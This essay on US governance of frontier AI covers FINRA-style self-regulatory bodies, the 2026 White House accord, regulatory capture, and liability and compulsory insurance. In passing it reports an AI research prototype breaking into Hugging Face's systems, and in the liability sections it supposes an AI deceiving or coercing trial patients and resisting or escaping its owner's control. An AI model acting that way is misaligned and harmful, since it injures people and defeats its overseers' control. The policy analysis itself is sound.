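Materiality also measures the potential loss to shareholders rather than to the public. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion a year. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion a year, or 0.1% of the company's value. Their expected loss would be the same if the damage were only $1 trillion. A risk that shareholders could reasonably regard as minor might therefore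 be intolerable to the public.

Companies can also avoid regular public reports by staying private. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. The delay also postpones the disclosures that a public company must make.

A new agency could focus on harm to the public and cover private companies too. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier developers rather than individual models. Such a law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research and development. The agency could then examine how the company secures its systems, trains its models and uses them internally, including research prototypes such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

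Entity-based regulation also works better when developers change how they build models. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without bringing its training compute above a legal threshold, but the developer's total spending would still show that it was working at the frontier. But a small company might reproduce a dangerous capability while staying below the spending threshold, so a law could let the agency designate such companies individually.

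### An SRO for AI, step by step

An SRO model would divide the work between a private body with technical staff and a public agency with the final say. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) sets out a detailed version, in which Congress would first choose the supervising agency. The SEC has the most experience with SROs, but it lacks the technical expertise and the arrangements for classified work that cyber and biological testing requires. Thomas would instead turn the part of CAISI that evaluates models into a separate agency within the Commerce Department.

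Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training, would have to join the industry body. Only a handful of models exceed that figure. The supervising agency would update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. If the industry body controlled the threshold, its existing members could use it to burden new competitors or deny them a vote.

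A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a share of spending on computing. The levy would make it harder for a developer to influence the SRO by threatening to withhold funds, and would let the SRO pay market salaries. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for about ten.

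A board would approve the rules and decide disputes. Member companies would elect its industry members, and independent members would outnumber them by two or three. In Thomas's April version, each company had its own seat and paid fees directly to the SRO. The elected seats and computing levy in the July version reduce the influence of any one company.

Technical staff would draft the rules with help from engineers on loan from the companies, and no rule would take effect until the supervising agency approved it. The agency could also require the SRO to produce a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Without that threat, the members would find it easiest to write one set of rules and not add to it.

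Testing would cover models that developers use only internally as well as those they sell. A model would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit how the developer selected its training data, trained the model and monitored it afterwards.

In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would have to complete further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company. In the July design, the SRO would mostly impose lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency. A company could appeal to the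 SRO's board, then to the agency and then to a federal court.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote on them. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model in the United States only after the SRO had certified it. For models with freely downloadable weights, the agency would keep a register of approved versions, and any business using such a model would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still obtain an unapproved model.

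Only Congress could make membership compulsory. The same law could protect members from antitrust claims when they coordinated on safety, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a joint slowdown. Thomas suggests that, until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version and make federal contracts depend on following its standards. That would give companies a reason to join, but a developer that did not need government business could stay out.

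### The Google, Hassabis and Bessent proposals

Google proposed a body of this kind in June 2026 and called it a "FARO", according to Thomas. In the long run, Google wanted each country to test its own companies' models and recognise approvals from other countries. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published a personal proposal for a Frontier AI Standards Body. Independent technical experts would run it, AI companies would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. It would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories.

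Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the proposal did not say how the body would get guaranteed access to models or handle classified findings. It also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that disputed a result. Thomas found the same gap in the other SRO proposals.

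Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised Hassabis's plan, but they did not necessarily agree on how much power a regulator should have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasted the plan with one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, like the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A voluntary start was easier for companies to accept because it postponed the decision about whether to compel them.

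Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported (in a story carried by Claims Journal) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would help set its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had both objected to the administration's recent interventions in their releases, and they could expect more predictable treatment from a permanent body. But the plan did not settle which tests the regulator would require or who would pay for it. It was also unclear what role the SEC would have in overseeing OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both privately held.

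Officials later circulated a draft executive order calling for an SRO for developers of the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also reported on August 28 that progress had stalled. On September 25 Trump ruled out making Bessent his AI czar and said he would appoint an AI adviser and create an AI force (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). Four days later he signed the voluntary accord. Even if he had signed the executive order, it could not have given an SRO the compulsory membership that FINRA has.

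### Certification in return for legal protection

In 2025 Dean Ball proposed a different mix of public and private control, called "private governance". The government would certify private bodies to set and check safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined and met the standards would receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models.

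If one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the body's certification for lax standards, every member could lose its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to join a strict body and watch one another. Thomas objects that the plan also allows for specialised bodies with few members, where this peer pressure would be weak.

The certifying bodies would also compete for members, which might tempt them to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies whose debt they rated paid them. The group penalty would counter this only if the government noticed lax standards in time. A developer that cared more about speed than about lawsuits could also decline to join, which a compulsory SRO would not allow.

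A California bill, SB 813, would create a government commission to license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that check a developer's safety practices. Developers that passed would gain some protection from liability. Thomas criticises the bill for leaving participation voluntary and for giving AI companies no direct part in setting the standards, even though they know the most about the technology. In the US Congress, Senator Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board, while bills in the House would rely on auditors.

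### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 applies to AI safety the same four layers of checks that a public company applies to its accounts (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In a public company, managers run internal controls, internal auditors test them, an outside accounting firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors reads the auditors' reports. Under the accord, the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into outside systems, so the accord as written covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

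AI auditing has no regulator like the one that oversees financial auditors. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had an outside auditor and an audit committee, but the auditor approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work, and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but Enron's history makes the question a reasonable one.

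The accord originally set no dates. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

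Each company has agreed to first deadlines at the end of December, by which time it is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have not yet had to show any results.

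The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, but the accord gives him no comparable powers over AI companies. The FTC might have some, because it can sue companies for deceiving consumers and has done so when companies broke their published privacy promises. If a developer advertised a safety audit that never took place, the FTC could try the same approach, though it would be harder to use if the audit took place but was superficial.

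Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The accord allows for its four steps to become law later. If Congress passed such a law, companies would already have the staff and procedures that a regulator would want to inspect. Even a weak accord could therefore make a later law easier to carry out, but it could also give Congress a reason to delay passing one.

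### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, is a clear example. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The association ran the market and was supposed to police it, but outsiders found the pattern. The SEC later required changes, including more seats for the public on the association's governing board.

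Thomas expects AI companies to favour strict enforcement because each will want its rivals scrutinised. The Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, but they all profited from wide price gaps. AI developers may likewise compete for customers but share an interest in tests that are quick and easy to pass.

Independent board members are the main defence against industry control. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. If one public member regularly sided with the industry, votes would be tied, and a second would give the industry a majority. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this kind of gradual shift in a board's loyalties. Thomas would require each new independent member to win majorities among both the industry members and the independent ones. That would let the companies block people they consider unqualified, but also anyone they expected to be strict.

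Nguyen and colleagues propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, while neutral funders pay for defining "safe" and public-interest institutions conduct the evaluations. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the plan still needs a source of neutral funding. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) also draws on finance and concludes that self-regulatory organisations (SROs) can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

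Large developers could also use the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Axios reports that critics have raised this concern about all three chief executives' plans. Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance hardly matters. That is convincing for a company training its own frontier model, but less so for a small one that adapts an open model and has to pay for safety testing.

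### Slow detection

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money, while the SEC and FINRA supervised parts of his business. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked for more money than Madoff had. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had examined and investigated his business several times. Its staff never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades had taken place.

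Thomas argues that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI developers. Having fewer firms to watch solves only part of the problem, because the SEC had already singled out Madoff and still accepted his firm's own records. An AI examiner would need evidence from outside the developer, such as a cloud provider's records of computing use, and would need to run some tests itself. It would also have far less time than the SEC had, since a dangerous model can do harm within days of its first use.

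### Constitutional limits and presidential control

Congress generally cannot give private bodies coercive power unless public officials supervise them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI industry body would face the same objection if it tried to ban a developer from the market, and might also face it over emergency suspensions.

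Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that more federal supervision would make a self-regulatory organization easier to defend in court but also slower, which undermines the purpose of having one. Securities regulation has moved toward closer supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted the government to keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" while the exchanges governed themselves. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and discipline.

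Frazier would create several specialised private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The private bodies would design and run tests. The government would decide whether to suspend a model or punish a company, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. CAISI would set minimum standards so that developers could not simply pick the most lenient evaluator. This plan is easier to defend legally, but a general-purpose model might need approval from several bodies at once.

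According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore dismiss the head of an AI regulator for being too strict with a favoured company or too lenient with a disfavoured one. Gadinis prefers independent standards and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026).

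Thomas would rely on the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for independence, because the president could not dismiss its private board. The protection would be incomplete, because the supervising agency would still approve the SRO's rules and budget and could veto new board members. Thomas would have Congress limit the subjects on which the agency could change the SRO's rules, require the agency to give reasons and let courts review disputes. Those limits would make political interference slower and more visible, but a president could still obstruct the SRO by having the agency withhold approval.

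## Liability and compulsory insurance for catastrophic harm

A new regulator would need an act of Congress and would answer to the president. Liability law already exists and judges apply it, so a person injured by an AI system can sue the developer today. Courts can handle ordinary injuries this way, but after a catastrophe, victims might be unable to prove their case and the developer might be unable to pay. Most proposals try to solve one or both of these problems by making lawsuits easier to win or by requiring developers to carry insurance.

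### How the threat of a lawsuit changes a developer's decisions

Most American injury cases depend on negligence. Under this rule, a developer must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm (its "duty of care") and pays only if it failed to take them. Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula in the 1940s. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. If isolating a test environment from the internet costs $10 million a year and removes a 1% annual chance of a $5 billion loss, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so a developer that skips the precaution is negligent.

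Under negligence law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, objects to this in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to consider whether to build a model at all. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that negligence law does not, because courts don't treat refraining from building or deploying a system as a reasonable precaution.

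Strict liability also removes the need to prove what went wrong inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply strict liability to frontier developers. The advocacy group argues mainly that outsiders cannot show a developer was negligent because they cannot see how it designed, trained and safeguarded its model.

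Victims would still have to prove causation. If criminals used a model to write malware that shut down a power grid, the grid's operator would have to show which model they used, and that without it the attack would have failed or done less damage. The developer could reply that the criminals had used several models, or that their deliberate act was the legal cause of the blackout. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

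If the victims win, the court orders the developer to pay damages. A legislature can require the developer to carry insurance that covers them. The insurer charges a premium and sets conditions, such as independent testing or continuous monitoring of AI agents. If the premium depends on the risk, a developer that improves its safeguards saves money every year, even if no accident occurs. But an insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones charges them all the same premium, so the premium gives none of them a reason to improve.

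Liability covers harm from unreleased models, which a testing law that applies only at release does not. For example, Hugging Face could in principle have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in.

### When the company cannot pay

A developer that considers only its own finances takes a precaution when

c < (p₀ − p₁) × q × min(L, A)

Here c is the annual cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the annual probabilities of the harm without and with the precaution, and q is the chance that the victims win in court. L is the size of the harm and A is what the company is worth. The formula uses the smaller of L and A because a company cannot lose more than it has.

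Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year. But because the company can't pay more than it is worth, the precaution reduces its expected payment by only $250 million, even if the victims are certain to win. The company would therefore reject the precaution if it cost $1 billion a year, although the benefit to society is two and a half times as large. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, the company would reject the precaution if it cost more than $125 million a year.

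Such a company is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award, so the prospect of paying them does not fully deter it. It may also choose the wrong precautions. A measure that reduced the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion, but not its likelihood, would save this company nothing, because it would go bankrupt either way.

How many AI companies could pay for a catastrophe depends on the size of the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more money from investors, which is probably easier for them now that both have grown. A $500 billion judgment would be hard for almost any company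 to pay.

Compulsory insurance therefore helps most with small companies. If a startup with $1 billion in assets bought a $20 billion policy, victims could collect up to $21 billion instead of $1 billion. The same policy for the $50 billion company would let them collect up to $70 billion, only 14% of the harm in the example.

### What the insurance would cost

The pure premium is the average amount an insurer expects to pay out each year. For a 0.1% annual chance of a $100 billion loss, it is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. A cap on the policy reduces the premium in proportion, since the insurer pays only up to the cap.

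| Annual chance of a $100 billion loss | Full cover | Cover capped at $20 billion | Cover capped at $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| 1% | $1 billion | $200 million | $20 million |

Nobody knows which row applies to a frontier developer, and this uncertainty raises the price. An insurer that considers 0.01% and 1% equally likely has to use their average, 0.505%. Its pure premium for full cover is then $505 million, about five times the figure for 0.1%.

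The insurer also needs enough capital to pay a claim. If it sets aside $20 billion and its investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, it has to charge a further $1 billion a year, which is 50 times the pure premium in the middle row. Insurers usually keep this cost down by covering thousands of unrelated risks, so that the same capital can support many policies. That is harder with frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and a single flaw or method of attack might affect several of them at once.

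Trout expects that insurers might charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year for catastrophic cover, if they offered it at all. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or 100 times the pure premium for a 0.1% risk.

A price like that might persuade a developer to do less risky work, but it would do little to reward better safeguards. If new safeguards halved the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, the pure premium on the $2 billion policy would fall by only $1 million a year. The insurer's conditions would probably matter more than its discounts. For example, it could refuse to cover a developer that would not isolate its test environments, without calculating how much the isolation reduced the risk.

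### Punitive damages for near misses

No court can collect damages after human extinction, or from a bankrupt company. Weil would have courts make developers pay in advance for the risk of harms that could not be compensated afterwards, by awarding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller, related harm. Courts can already add punitive damages to ordinary compensation in cases of malice or recklessness.

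Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but it reveals that the system does not behave as its developer intended. If deploying the system also created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the value of human extinction, divided among the injured patients. Each patient's share would be

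S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system. C_P is the patient's own loss, and C_T is the total loss for which courts can award compensation. E_P measures how much precautions against the patient's injury also reduce the risk of uncompensable harm. It is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they reduce it by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

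American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people makes N equal to $80 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of a $100 million total loss, and whose injury had an average relation to the larger risk, would receive 1% of that, or $800 million.

An $80 billion award would bankrupt the $50 billion company from the earlier example, so punitive damages can also exceed what a company is able to pay, which is the problem they are meant to solve. The award also depends heavily on the estimate of N. A jury that believed the chance of extinction was one in 100,000 would award $800 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR could estimate how likely a model is to be capable of causing a given catastrophe, and how likely a capable model is to cause it. Evaluators do not yet have a reliable way to measure the second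 probability.

The proposal also works only if small accidents usually come before large ones. Weil concedes that it would deter little if developers did not expect them to. A developer might also try to prevent the small, visible accidents without reducing the larger danger. The ratio E_P / E_A partly addresses this by assigning the highest damages to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. But higher damages for near misses would also give companies a stronger reason to conceal them, so the damages would have to come with a duty to report incidents.

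American law is also an obstacle. Courts do not award punitive damages for ordinary negligence, so Weil expects the change would probably need legislation. A statute might not be enough, because the Supreme Court has set constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it suggested that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and the patient above would receive 800 times. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more favourable to Weil's proposal. The Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did.

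There is little evidence that punitive damages make companies safer. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, an older review, describes a study that found no fewer environmental or safety violations in the 46 states that allowed punitive damages than in the four that did not. The data may have been too limited to show a difference.

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler rule called "foom liability". "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so fast that nobody can control it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he would charge extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a similar way, and would require developers to insure against them. The extra damages are (M + H) × Fᵏ, where H is the harm, M is a fixed amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. Legislators choose M and F. The exponent k is the number of warning signs, from a list of eight, that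 contributed to the harm. The list includes deliberate deception, resistance to the owner's control and negligent monitoring. If M is zero and F is 2, the extra damages for a $10 million harm would be $80 million with three warning signs and $2.56 billion with all eight.

A jury could count warning signs much more easily than estimate the chance of extinction. But M and F are arbitrary, and the list might leave out the sign that matters most. If an AI system tried to escape control and its developer stopped it before anyone was hurt, nobody would have an injury to sue over, though a regulator could still fine the developer.

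### What insurers offer now

According to Trout, ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small losses AI has caused so far, such as losses from false outputs or copyright infringement. Insurers wrote many of these policies without considering AI, so the wording neither includes nor excludes it, and American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

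These policies already covered few catastrophes. Insurers almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim. A cyberattack on a power grid could fall under both the war and infrastructure exclusions.

Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, mainly to businesses that use AI or build products with it. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did at the start. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, insures AI agents that meet its own standard, AIUC-1, under which independent auditors test whether an agent leaks data, gives harmful answers or can be manipulated. Insurers can use such standards to make safety practices a condition of cover, but AIUC-1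 addresses everyday failures of commercial products, not mass harm.

The insurance available is small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects that no insurer would sell a policy above about $500 million.

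### Nuclear power, oil spills, terrorism and cyberattacks

Legislators have dealt with reluctant insurers before. Three federal schemes and the largely unregulated market for cyber insurance show the main choices.

| Risk | Who must have or offer cover | Amount | Losses above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Reactor operators must have it | $500 million per site, then about $15.8 billion from all operators together | Congress decides whether to compensate victims |
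| Offshore oil spills | Operators must prove that they can pay | $35 million to $150 million for most facilities | The operator, up to any legal limit, then a federal fund |
| Terrorism | Insurers must offer it; customers may decline | The government pays 80% of losses above each insurer's deductible, within a $100 billion annual cap | Nobody has to pay |
| Cyberattacks | No general federal requirement | Set by contract | The policyholder |

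The nuclear scheme, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, is the closest match for AI because it covers a small number of companies with a remote chance of causing an enormous loss. Each site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16.3 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. The most serious American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers only about $71 million. The Japanese government later put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion, about 12 times what the American scheme would provide.

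Sharing the second layer of coverage gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of all the others. The nuclear industry can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors, but if five AI developers had to raise the same $15.8 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion after a rival's accident. The largest could afford it, but a startup might not survive. Another drawback is that the cap makes every operator partly judgment-proof, since the law excuses it from paying for damage above that limit.

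Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Act requires large ships to carry a certificate showing that their operators can pay for a spill, and most offshore facilities need proof of between $35 million and $150 million. These sums were far too small for the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which cost BP more than $60 billion. BP could pay mainly because it was one of the world's largest companies, and a smaller operator might have gone bankrupt. The government also keeps a fund for spills, financed mostly by a tax on each barrel of oil. Trout considers this the worst arrangement for safety because a careless company pays the same rate as a careful one.

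A government can revive a collapsed insurance market, as the United States did for terrorism. Few insurers had priced in an attack like that of September 11, 2001, and many stopped covering terrorism afterwards. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer it again and promised federal help with the largest losses. The government charges nothing in advance for this guarantee, though it can recover some of the money from policyholders later. A similar guarantee for AI would make insurers more willing to sell policies, but if it were free it would also subsidise the riskiest developers. A government could charge a premium based on the risk, but would find it as hard to calculate as private insurers do.

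Cyber insurers have done better than many people expected. They kept policy limits low at first, excluded many catastrophes and expanded cover as they gained experience. In 2017 the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. According to Trout, insurers tend to price a danger reasonably well once they know about it, even with poor data, and suffer ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered. Many possible AI catastrophes are now widely known, which makes them somewhat more insurable, but a new model may also pose dangers nobody has thought of.

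### Whether insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that won't pay for the damage has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that when laws requiring car insurance led more American drivers to buy it, traffic deaths rose.

Risk-based pricing can reverse the effect. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks, which contaminate drinking water. After a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers, costly leaks became more than 20% less frequent. The insurers charged more for old or badly protected tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace them. But insurers could judge a tank by its age and construction, and frontier models have no equally simple indicator of risk.

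Trout finds that insurers reduce risk most when they specialise in one industry, and especially when their customers own them. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist insurer with outside investors, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on the results. An insurer with many competitors has less reason to invest in safety research, because its rivals can offer lower prices to the customers it has made safer.

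The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* describes several ways a requirement could go wrong. An AI company might cut back on testing once it was insured, or advertise the policy as proof that its product was safe. Insurers that lacked information might charge two developers the same price even if one tested its models much more thoroughly, so the safer company would in effect subsidise the riskier one. More people might also sue, knowing that somebody could pay, which would help genuine victims but encourage weak claims. The memo recommends making the company pay part of every loss, basing the price on risk and giving the insurer the right to inspect.

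Even a well-designed system would be an expensive way to compensate people. The review of tort liability cited above estimates that victims who file claims receive 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the system, with the rest going to lawyers and insurers' expenses. The case for compulsory AI insurance therefore depends mostly on whether it would prevent accidents. The car and fuel-tank studies suggest it would do so only if insurers could observe what developers do and respond to it.

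### Two ways to design a requirement

Trout compares two versions of compulsory insurance. In the weaker one, many AI companies would have to insure against a wide range of harms, with coverage limits of about $100 million. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a company could use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. The largest developers would then insure themselves, and nobody outside the company would check their work.

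In the stronger version, only the few frontier developers would need insurance, and only against named catastrophes such as an attack with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. They would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer and could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Since no insurer sells such policies today, Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

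A mutual could draw on the developers' engineers, and each member would have a reason to watch the others because it would share their losses. But it would be as open to capture as an industry-run regulator. Trout warns that under negligence law, a monopoly insurer could limit its losses by keeping industry standards low, because courts often compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive, because the insurer would have to pay regardless of the standard.

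The amount of required cover is a compromise. A $2 billion policy would pay for 2% of a $100 billion catastrophe, so it would do little for the victims. It is meant to expose an insurer to a large enough loss that it hires experts and inspects developers properly. If the requirement were much larger, developers might be unable to find an insurer and have to stop work. Trout regards that outcome as a failure of the policy, though someone who wanted a slowdown might not.

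Weil would deliberately give insurers this power. The amount of insurance required would rise with a system's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before deployment, and a developer could go ahead only if it found insurance it could afford. A more cautious insurer could then stop a dangerous training run that an overconfident developer would have started. But a private company would be making something close to a licensing decision, with even less information than a government evaluator would have. American law could not impose the requirement on developers that operated entirely abroad, and other countries might accept policies from insurers that could never pay.

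### Liability bills in Congress and the states

American legislators have concentrated on making lawsuits easier to win. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. People could sue a developer on grounds including defective design and failure to warn, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits before offering its system there, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy.

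The senators presented the bill mainly as protection for children who use chatbots. Courts had already begun moving in the same direction. *AI as a Product*, from the UIC Law Library, describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case over a teenager's suicide in which a federal judge let a product liability claim go forward in 2025. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

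The AI LEAD Act deals with insolvency in one limited way. A deployer, the business that offers an AI system to its own customers, can ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is bankrupt, the victim may still be able to pursue the deployer. This could help someone harmed by a chatbot, but few deployers could pay for a catastrophe.

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn circulated a broader draft that would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, victims would not have to show that a safer design existed if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The draft would also preempt state AI laws.

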